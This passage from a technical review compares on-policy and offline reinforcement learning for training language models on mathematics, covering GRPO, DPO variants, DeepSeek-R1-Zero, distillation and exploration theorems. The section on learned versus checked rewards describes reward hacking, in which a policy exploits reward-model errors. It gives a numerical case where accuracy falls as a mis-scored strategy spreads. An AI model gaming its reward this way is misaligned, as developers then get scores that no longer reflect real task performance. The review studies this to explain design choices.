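$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}], \qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

averaged over problems. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that wrote the solutions, and $\rho_i$ measures how much more probable solution $y_i$ has become since then. The clip function limits how far one batch can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, a solution with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%.

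DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses GRPO because it takes less compute than PPO. According to its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy, and its task is hard in long reasoning because a later passage may revise or contradict an earlier one. In a comparison on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO with one parameter at its default value, but nearly as well after DeepSeek tuned it. GRPO's main advantage in this comparison was therefore convenience, and both algorithms learn from fresh samples.

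A group baseline also has drawbacks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an advantage is meaningful only relative to the rest of the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare outcomes. If four of the eight solutions were correct, each would have an advantage of +1, compared with +2.65 for a single success. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is nonetheless equivalent, in the limit of large samples, to an ideal method that has access to the policy's true expected reward at every stage. The estimate is therefore accurate for solutions the model samples, but it provides no information about any others.

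### How each update improves the next samples

The useful comparisons change as B becomes more common. The following table assumes that B's success rate stays at 50%, C's share stays at 0.01%, and solutions are scored by correctness.

| Share of attempts using B | Average numbers of A and B in 16 solutions | Pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution | Share of those pairs where both use B | Chance that any of 16 solutions uses C |
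|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.2 and 4.8 | 26% | 18% | 0.16% |
| 60% | 6.4 and 9.6 | 42% | 43% | 0.16% |
| 95% | 0.8 and 15.2 | 50% | 90% | 0.16% |

At the start, most useful pairs contrast a correct B solution with a failed A solution, and a stored data set keeps that mix. By the time B makes up 95% of the model's current samples, nearly all useful pairs from those samples contrast a successful use of B with a failed one, so the model could learn to raise B's success rate above 50%. The chance of seeing C stays the same throughout.

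Kim and colleagues formalise this process for online DPO in a theorem they call the coverage improvement principle. They describe each response by a list of numbers, its features, and each policy by the weights it gives to those features. The target is the policy that maximises the KL-regularised reward. Their coverage constant, written κ here, compares how much the features vary among the target's responses with how much they vary among the sampled ones. It is 1 when the model already matches the target. A large value means the samples hardly vary in some respect that matters for the target.

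Let $\Delta_k$ be the distance between the model's weights and the target's after $k$ updates, and let $\kappa(\Delta)$ be the worst coverage constant within distance Δ of the target. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the bound for one update has the form

$$\Delta_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{a\,\kappa(\Delta_k)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $a$ is a constant. An update that brings the model closer to the target also lowers κ, which makes the next batch of the same size more accurate.

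For example, with the general upper bound $\kappa(\Delta)=e^{2\Delta}$, a starting distance of 4.6, and batches just large enough for the first update to halve that distance, four updates on samples from the current model reduce the distance to 2.3, 0.23, 0.029 and 0.024. It then levels off because $n$ is finite. If all four batches came from the starting model instead, κ would stay at about 9,900 and the final distance would be 1.15.

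In these terms, the worst-case lower bound of Kim and colleagues for offline learning is about $\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to come within distance ε of the target. On-policy DPO needs about

$$\max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ \kappa\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

pairs in total, where $R$ is the largest distance that the setting allows and κ is its value at that distance. At ε = 0.01, the leading factor multiplying κ is 10,000 offline and about 4.6 on-policy.

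The figure of 4.6 leaves out $R$ and applies only when the term with κ is larger. With $R$ = 5 and κ = 10,000, $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ is the larger term, so on-policy DPO would need about 250,000 pairs. Offline learning would need about 100 million, which is still 400 times as many.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Policies are linear softmax policies, which means that a weighted sum of known features determines how far each response's probability departs from the starting model's.
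- The target is one of these policies, and its responses vary in every feature.
- Labels follow the true Bradley-Terry preferences. They can be noisy, but the judge has no systematic bias.
- The coverage constant falls regularly as the policy approaches the target.
- Every batch is large enough, which means at least of the order of κ.

The last condition matters most for discovery. Both offline and on-policy learning need a first batch of about κ pairs from the starting model, and on-policy learning becomes faster only after that batch. The theorem explains why a model can refine a strategy quickly once its samples carry some information about it, but not how the model could get that information from few samples.

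Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on coverage in a second algorithm, but they have to change the sampler. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, computed in advance to be informative about all the features. Two rounds are then enough. Computing that distribution requires the features of every possible response, which nobody could list for written mathematical solutions.

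Their experiments fit the theory but concern summaries and general chat. For chat, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, either for three passes over one set of pairs or for three rounds with new pairs each time. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, rose from 32.0% to 41.3% with fixed pairs and to 45.4% with new ones. The on-policy model was at 39.8% after one round, so its lead came from renewing the data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the two models ended at 76.5% and 77.3%, a difference too small to count as evidence about mathematics.

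### From learned rewards to checked answers

Fresh samples help only if the scores are right. On-policy training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose that the rare strategy in the running example never works, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1. With β = 0.05, the KL-regularised optimum would use it in 88% of attempts, and the success rate would fall from 15% to 6%. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits errors in the reward instead of getting better at the task.

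DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these models, whether they judge final answers or single steps, are vulnerable to it in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. For mathematics, the team used a verifiable reward based on whether the model's answer matched the reference answer. This check takes little computing power, and it doesn't become less accurate when the policy moves to unfamiliar solutions.

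This change keeps the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating but removes preferences from it. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Zhao and colleagues classify both RLVR and RLHF as on-policy learning. People who refer to on-policy RLHF for mathematics today mostly mean RLVR.

Answer checking has limits too. DeepSeek's mathematical training set contained 26,000 questions, from regional contests to international Olympiads, but no proofs, because the team found their correctness hard to determine. The reward also doesn't separate a good strategy from a lucky attempt, since a correct solution receives the same reward whether it uses B or C. Training can favour C over B only if C appears often enough for its higher success rate to show.

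Learned preferences still had a role in other tasks. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs, none of them about reasoning questions. The last stage of training its R1 model lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used preference rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes this order to the fragility of early reasoning skills, which rule-based rewards establish safely before preference rewards become feasible.

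### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

The best-known early large-scale test of this approach is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been through pre-training (next-token prediction). The team skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict the model's exploration. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, and the reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the right format. The training questions covered mathematics, code, science and logic.

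Each update used 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 updates. A strategy that the starting model used once in 10,000 attempts on every question would appear about 530 times, even if training never made it more common. An equally rare strategy that suited only one question would probably not appear at all. Sampling was only approximately on-policy, because the model wrote 8,192 solutions at a time and the team split them into 16 batches, one per update. The last batch therefore came from a model 15 updates old.

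The KL penalty was weak, with β = 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 updates. Replacing the reference allows drift to accumulate. Kim and colleagues show that, in a related method, $K$ rounds with penalty β give the same policy as one round with penalty β/K if each round reaches its optimum. In the running example, if the reward of C is known, 20 rounds at β = 1 would give the same policy as one round at β = 0.05, which uses C in 88% of attempts. Kim and colleagues regard this as a flaw because the policy eventually collapses onto the response with the highest reward. In mathematics, the collapse does less harm to accuracy, but it can eliminate alternative strategies.

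During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human participant. The solutions grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model reconsidered a step.

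In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation. The scores support the claim that a model can improve greatly without human example solutions in post-training. They don't isolate the effect of training on fresh samples, because there was no matching run trained on stored solutions.

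The evidence that the model found new strategies is weaker still. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its data contained answers by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* itself says that this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. By this account, reinforcement learning was at least partly sharpening what the model could already do. Longer solutions are not clear evidence of new strategies either, because the original GRPO algorithm has a bias that can favour longer responses. *OR Else* (2026) notes that a later revision, Dr. GRPO, corrects this bias.

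R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek did not release the model as its main product. It built DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME and the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO).

| Model | Training | AIME | CNMO |
|---|---|---|---|
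| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 88.1% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of example solutions | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| R1 Dev3 | Further fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning with rule-based and preference rewards | 79.8% | 78.8% |

Much of the data for the first fine-tuning stage consisted of correct solutions from R1-Zero, rewritten in a more readable style. A few thousand such examples were enough to reach 59.0% on AIME, so solutions one model finds on-policy can be useful as stored data for another. The final stage, the only one with preference rewards, added 1.7 points on AIME and raised the score on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, from 75.6 to 92.3.

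Published work from 2026 keeps the basic design of R1-Zero but changes parts of it. *OR Else* replaces GRPO's clipped objective with a different limit on how far an update can move the policy, but keeps the group-relative advantages. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains models to use tools in mathematical reasoning. It also uses groups of samples and a rule-based check of the answer, but drops the KL penalty. Without that penalty, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back towards the starting model, and how far it moves from that model depends on which correct solutions it happens to sample.

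## The view that stored data is enough if it is good or renewed now and then

DeepSeek ran no matching experiment on stored solutions, so R1-Zero's success does not show that stored data is insufficient. Some researchers argue that on-policy sampling in principle adds nothing to what a stored data set contains. Others accept that the data must be renewed but think a few renewals are enough.

### When online and offline training agree

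*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, under idealised assumptions, RLHF and offline preference training return the same policies. The proof treats a policy as a reward model, with the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward:

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

The simplest version has no reference model. Its reinforcement learning stage maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The argument then takes four steps:

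1. RLHF first finds the reward function that makes the observed preferences most probable.
2. If the available reward functions are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies, this best-fitting reward is $\log\hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$.
3. The policy that maximises average reward plus entropy is proportional to $\exp(r)$. For the reward $\log\hat\pi$, that is $\hat\pi$ itself.
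4. Offline training searches the same policies directly for the one whose log-probabilities best explain the pairs, so it also returns $\hat\pi$.

A second theorem extends the result to DPO and to RLHF with a KL penalty. The results rest on these assumptions:

- The reward model and the policy belong to the same function class, so every reward function corresponds to a policy and every policy to a reward function. Developers come close to this when they build the reward model from the same network as the policy. An answer checker departs from it.
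- Both methods learn from the same preference pairs.
- Every stage of training reaches its exact optimum.
- In the version with a reference model, the network can represent the policies that would fit the pairs best if there were no limit on its form.

The theorems don't require the pairs to cover all good responses, because they concern whether the methods agree, not how good the result is. In the running example, pairs that compare only A and B don't determine C's reward under RLHF or C's probability under DPO. The theorems are compatible with the separation that Song and colleagues proved, since their clipped reward model cannot represent every policy.

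*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also draws on the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information to it. Fitting a reward model to the pairs can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any, and neither can sampling from the policy. This is a strong objection to the idea that a model can learn about preferences from its own samples alone. But if people or a checker judge the new samples, their judgements may contain information that the stored pairs lack.

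The paper suggests that analogous arguments apply to training with a verifier. They do in the sense that an answer key settles in advance which solutions are correct, but the model still has to find those solutions. The theorem assumes exact optimisation, which removes this search from the problem. With a weak KL penalty and a known reward for C, the exact optimum uses C in most attempts, but a real training run may never sample it. The theorem therefore leaves open how either method would find a rare strategy. In the paper's experiments on summaries, online DPO still did better than offline DPO, which the paper attributes to reward models being easier to learn than policies.

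Poor results with DPO are also weak evidence against stored data in general, because the fault may lie in the loss. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, DPO and related losses cannot bring a model closer to the ideal policy on prompts where it is weak without moving it away from that policy on prompts where it was already ideal. Their alternative losses avoid this while using the same kind of preference data.

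### Solutions from a stronger model

Stored data can contain strategies that the learner lacks if the solutions come from another source. In distillation, for example, developers fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on solutions from a stronger one, the teacher. They usually train the student to assign higher probability to the teacher's solutions, without using preference pairs.

Suppose a teacher solves the example problem with C in 88% of its attempts, and the student is the starting model, which uses C once in 10,000. If the student has one independent score per strategy, fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions raises C's score on average in proportion to the difference between the two shares, which is about 0.88. On-policy training with a reward for correct answers raises it in proportion to C's current share times its advantage over the average reward, or 0.0001 × 0.85. The increase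 from fine-tuning is about 10,000 times as large because the student can learn from the teacher's uses of C without first producing C itself.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, and fine-tuned the other, with no reinforcement learning, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

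| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 500 MATH problems | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, by 25.6 points on single attempts at AIME. For a developer who has access to R1, this is good evidence that stored solutions are the better choice. It is weaker evidence about which of the two ways of learning is better, because the distilled model benefited from a 671-billion-parameter teacher and the comparison doesn't count the resources used to train that teacher.

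The size of distillation's advantage also varies. In DeepSeek's comparison it is 13.1 points, averaged over single attempts on the four tests. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral on a 24-billion-parameter model, where distillation led by only 1.8 points (60.7 against 58.9). According to *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on these models, reinforcement learning after distillation brought substantial gains. DeepSeek also expected such gains but left the experiment to others.

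Distilled models can also solve problems that their starting models rarely solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 had a clearly higher pass@k than the original model at every number of attempts tested. The paper concludes that the distilled model had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher. This is plausible, but pass@k counts solved problems, so it cannot distinguish a new strategy from more reliable use of a known one.

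If the student did learn new strategies, the teacher must have had them first. R1 acquired its reasoning through pre-training, fine-tuning and on-policy reinforcement learning. Mistral's case is clearer, because it trained the teacher, Magistral Medium, with reinforcement learning alone and took the student's data from correct solutions that the teacher wrote during that training. In both cases, distillation passed on what the teacher had learned, so the teacher had to discover any new strategies. The strongest available model has no stronger model to learn from, though it can still learn from people. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

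Dividing the work between large and small models may still make sense. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion or more parameters did improve. Size was not the only factor, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% on AIME through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version of the same model.

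### Which stored responses matter

Preference pairs can pass on a teacher's strategies too. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises DPO's loss when the preferred and dispreferred responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

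If the dispreferred responses come from the reference model and β = 1, the other terms cancel and DPO reproduces $\pi_w$, the distribution of the preferred responses. If the preferred responses came from the teacher in the last example, the trained model would use C in 88% of attempts, as the teacher does. Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve.

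They also state that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of a good response that is absent from the data. That is too strong for a real network, where responses share parameters and training on some can change the probability of others. But the data do provide no direct signal about the absent response.

Pan and colleagues found support for the emphasis on preferred responses in general chat, but little in mathematics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts and answers, after a reward model had sorted five answers to each prompt by quality. They varied one answer in the pair while keeping the other fixed.

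| Varied response | Range of scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | Range of scores on GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 25.8 to 36.5 | 78.6 to 80.4 |
| Dispreferred | 33.6 to 36.5 | 79.0 to 80.8 |

On GSM8K, both ranges span 1.8 points, and the score did not rise steadily with the quality of the preferred response. The test provides little evidence about competition mathematics, since the training prompts were general and the problems are at grade-school level.

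Pan and colleagues also examined DPO with fixed preferred responses and dispreferred responses sampled from the current model. Early in training, DPO weights all pairs about equally, raising the probability of each preferred response and lowering that of each sampled one. The updates against the sampled responses cancel on average, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the model's own samples is zero. Training is then approximately fine-tuning on the preferred responses with a weak KL penalty. On GSM8K, this form of online DPO scored 79.7%, and plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses scored 79.5%. Fresh samples are therefore of little use if the model only learns to avoid them. To build on its own progress, the model also needs new preferred responses.

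Whether a model's own responses are good training data also depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave three models two rounds of DPO, using either stored UltraFeedback answers or the model's own answers in each round. The same automatic judge labelled the preference pairs from both sources. After one round, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were as follows.

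| Model | Before training | Stored answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr gained most from stored answers in the first round and from its own answers in the second, which took it to 33.3%. The paper proposes that a model first needs diverse answers to learn what people prefer, and in a second stage benefits more from high-quality answers close to what it already writes. The experiment tested chat, so it doesn't show that the same pattern holds in mathematics. Still, it fits the running example, where a model that rarely produces a good strategy gains more from someone else's examples of it than from its own attempts.

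### A strong model trained on one stored set

In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) achieved one of the best results for offline training in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 solutions by R1-0528, a later version of R1. They then chose 6,068 hard questions that had required long solutions from R1-0528 and that it had sometimes got wrong. The fine-tuned model wrote eight solutions to each, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checked them against the known answers.

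After filtering, 14,512 correct and 15,703 incorrect solutions remained. Lu and colleagues gave each correct solution a reward $R_i$ of 1 and each incorrect one −1, then minimised

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i R_i\,\bar\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $\bar\pi_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of a solution's tokens, as in Off-RL. Training lasted 800 steps with 128 solutions each, or about 3.4 passes through the data, and the model wrote no new solutions during it.

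| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average solution length in tokens, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 85.7% | 84.2% | 22,535 and 25,993 |
| After offline reinforcement learning | 90.9% | 85.6% | 30,560 and 39,835 |
| R1-0528 (teacher) | 91.4% | 87.5% | not reported |

The result shows that stored samples can still improve a model that is already strong, though most of this model's strength came from the teacher. Offline reinforcement learning added 5.2 points on one test and 1.4 on the other, or about 1.6 and 0.4 problems out of 30. Lu and colleagues present their method as more stable and efficient than online training, but they report no online run from the same fine-tuned model, so it is unclear which method would have done better.

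The experiment's design also makes the discovery of new strategies unlikely. Like Oh and colleagues, Lu and colleagues discarded every question on which all eight solutions failed, and these are the questions on which a new strategy would have mattered most. The final model was more accurate on problems that call for long solutions, but this could reflect more persistent use of methods it had learned from R1-0528. It still scored slightly below its teacher on both tests. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that offline reinforcement learning "cannot iteratively discover increasingly complex reasoning paths". They recommend it for refining models that already perform well, and propose hybrid methods with repeated sampling as future work.

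### Renewing the data between rounds

Iterative DPO is such a hybrid. It follows the same cycle as online DPO, but the model trains on a large batch of its own solutions before it writes new ones, so the data become increasingly off-policy within each round.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model called DPO-VP in six rounds. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,000 of the harder questions from MATH, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. When performance levelled off after three rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and finally 1.2, which makes improbable tokens more likely. The following table compares the average accuracy of DPO-VP and other models trained from the same base on five sets of mathematics problems.

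| Model | Method | Questions | Average accuracy | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None (starting model) | None | 32.0% | None |
| SimpleRL-Zero | On-policy RLVR | 8,000 | 48.8% | 32 H100 GPUs, 1.5 days |
| PURE-VR | On-policy RLVR | 8,000 | 47.7% | 8 A100 GPUs, 1 day |
| DPO-R1-Zero | Iterative DPO | 200,000 | 47.0% | Not reported |
| DPO-VP | Iterative DPO | 8,000 | 48.2% | 4 A800 GPUs, under 1 day |

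Tu and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning performance with less computation. Only SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR are relevant to that claim, because DPO-R1-Zero was itself trained with iterative DPO. DPO-VP's accuracy is practically the same as theirs. One more correct answer on AIME, which has 30 problems, would raise the five-test average by 0.67 points, more than the gap between DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero. DPO-VP took less than four GPU-days on four GPUs, or about three days on a single one. That is a considerable saving compared with SimpleRL-Zero's 48 GPU-days, but a smaller one compared with PURE-VR's eight.

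These figures are good evidence that a model can reach this level of accuracy without new data after every update. They don't show that fixed data are enough, since DPO-VP generated new solutions six times. Tu and colleagues classify their method as online reinforcement learning that is highly off-policy.

An experiment with a single round of training suggests that much of the gain was sharpening, meaning that the model became more likely to give correct answers it could already find. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 74.2% when the model always chose the most probable token, but pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, hardly changed, going from 87.8% to 87.6%. On Minerva-Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, however, pass@8 rose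 from 35.3% to 41.2%. Llama-3.1-8B barely improved, averaging 25.4% over four tests before training and 25.7% after it. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the starting model's lack of behaviors such as reflection and backtracking.

In the solutions Tu and colleagues analysed, DPO-VP often re-evaluated its work, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did so before training. They conclude that DPO strengthened this tendency but did not introduce it. They also concede that over long training DPO lacks exploration and the potential for sustained improvement.

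## The view that sampling from the current model is not yet exploration

Online and iterative methods solve the problem of stale data by adding fresh samples from the model. Some researchers argue that these methods can still miss strategies, because a model mostly samples responses to which it already assigns high probability. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, since unfamiliar responses turn up only by chance. Deliberate exploration instead steers the model towards responses about which the data provide little information. Xie and colleagues treat stale data and missing strategies as separate problems, arguing that offline DPO can do worse than RLHF because it lacks fresh samples, but that both can fail if the starting model hardly ever produces the best response.

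### A case in which online DPO learns nothing

Xie and colleagues prove this for a single prompt with two possible responses. The good response has a reward of 1 and the mediocre one a reward of ½. The starting model, which also serves as the reference model, gives the good response with probability

$$\varepsilon = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{8\beta}\Big)$$

In each round, this version of online DPO samples one pair and refits the policy to all the pairs collected so far. The proof has three steps:

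1. The chance that both responses are the mediocre one is $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, which is at least $1-2\varepsilon$.
2. A pair of identical responses has a margin of zero under every policy, so its loss is always $\log 2$. The data give no reason to prefer one policy to another, and DPO may simply keep the starting model.
3. The next round then has the same odds. Over $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds, the chance that the good response never appears is about 37%.

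If the good response never appears, every policy that online DPO has produced falls at least 1/8 short of the best value of the KL-regularised objective. The number of rounds is $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$, which is about 134,000 at β = 0.01 and six at β = 0.05. This number grows as β falls because the proof makes the good response rarer. At β = 0.01, the starting model produces it about once in 268,000 attempts.

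This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that such cases are common. In the proof, DPO chooses between only two policies, the starting model and the optimal one, and resolves every tie in favour of the starting model. There is also only one prompt, so practice on other problems cannot help. A real network might learn something from other problems that makes the good response more likely. Still, the result agrees with the theorem of Kim and colleagues, in which on-policy learning speeds up only after a first batch large enough to contain the relevant information.

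### Groups that teach nothing and groups that miss the rare success

GRPO has a similar weakness, because it learns only from mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is mixed with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of including at least one correct solution. For a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 1.6%, and the model would write about 1,000 solutions on average before a group gave it any training signal. Larger groups raise this chance roughly in proportion to their size, to 6.2% with 64 attempts.

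A mixed group can also teach the wrong lesson about a rare strategy. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update but contains no example of a particular rare kind of correct solution. If μ is the chance of any correct solution and τ the chance of the rare kind, the probability is

$$(1-\tau)^G-(\mu-\tau)^G-(1-\mu)^G$$

For strategy C, this gives 25% with groups of 2, 92% with groups of 16 and over 99% with groups of 64. The figure is low for groups of 2 because very small groups often produce no update at all. It falls to 19% with groups of 16,384 because such large groups usually contain C. At the practical group sizes in between, most updates reinforce common solutions without any evidence about the rare one.

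Plyusov and colleagues also show that the total probability of correct solutions can rise while correct solutions outside the group become less likely. They simulated a policy over 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of the correct responses rose with every group size, but with intermediate group sizes it became concentrated on fewer of them. Small and very large groups preserved more of the original correct responses. Plyusov and colleagues caution that the group sizes at which this concentration happens depend on the starting distribution and don't carry over to language models.

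### The running example under on-policy training

The average update would eventually find strategy C. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, an unreviewed single-author preprint from October 2026, models training with verifiable rewards as a change in the shares of different strategies. If $w_0(j)$ is the starting share of strategy $j$ and $f_j$ its success rate, the share after training time $t$ is

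$$w_t(j)=\frac{w_0(j)\,e^{t f_j}}{\sum_i w_0(i)\,e^{t f_i}}$$

This has the same form as the KL-regularised optimum, with $t$ in place of 1/β. For the three strategies it gives the following shares.

| Training time t | A | B | C | Chance that 16 solutions include C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29.99% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 75.9% | 0.19% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 94.3% | 1.7% | 24% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 87.7% | 11.8% | 87% |
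| 16 | under 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.8% | over 99.9% |

C grows from the first step and catches up with B at a training time of about 16. But the formula assumes that every update reflects C's true success rate, while a real update reflects only the solutions in the batch. At the start, 99.84% of groups of 16 contain no C solution, so they give no direct signal about C.

The next table shows what happens as long as C never appears in a group, if each strategy has its own independent score.

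| Share of B | Share of C | Average number of groups of 16 until one includes C, at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 0.0100% | 625 |
| 50% | 0.0109% | 570 |
| 95% | 0.0048% | 1,300 |
| 99% | 0.0022% | 2,900 |
| 99.9% | 0.0007% | 9,100 |

As with DPO on stored pairs, C first becomes slightly more common and then rarer as B takes over. So the better the model becomes at using B, the longer it takes for C to appear in its samples.

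A single C solution would not change much either. Even if every text that uses C benefited equally, GRPO's usual clipping limit of 20% would keep one appearance from raising C's share beyond about 0.012%, from 0.010%. It would take about 35 such appearances for C to turn up in one of every 16 solutions on average.

The formula gives an optimistic estimate even with unlimited samples. It describes the natural policy gradient, a method that compensates for how rarely the model uses a strategy. An ordinary gradient update does not, so the change in C's score is proportional to C's own small share. With independent scores and the same step size, C's share would first fall to about 3 in 10 million and match B's only at a training time of about 7 million, instead of 16. Liu argues that GRPO stays close to the formula, but supports this with numerical evidence, not a full proof. A real network shares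 parameters between strategies, so its behaviour could differ from both calculations.

### Does every gain have a price?

Liu uses the same model to argue that a gain in average accuracy can require a loss on some problems, however many samples the policy draws. In this model, a policy uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. If each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, which Liu calls exclusive specialisation, then every update that raises average accuracy makes some problem harder. This is because the strategies' shares add up to one, so if one strategy gains, another must lose, and the problems that only the losing strategy can solve become harder. Strategy A, for example, never solves the problem in the running example, but it might be the only way to solve another one. A shift from A to B would then lower the success rate on that other problem.

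More generally, Liu proves that there is no "free lunch" exactly when each problem can be given a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted sum of success rates.

It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best one for some problem. Liu gives this counterexample:

| Problem | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Second | 90% | 100% | 96% |
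| Third | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A model that uses strategy 1 in 60% of its attempts and strategy 2 in the other 40% solves the three problems with probabilities of 96%, 94% and 50%. If it switched entirely to strategy 3, the probabilities would be 96%, 96% and 100%. None would fall, because strategy 3 is nearly as good as the specialist strategies on their own problems. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a gain from C. If C worked on every problem, switching to it wouldn't lower the probability of solving any of them.

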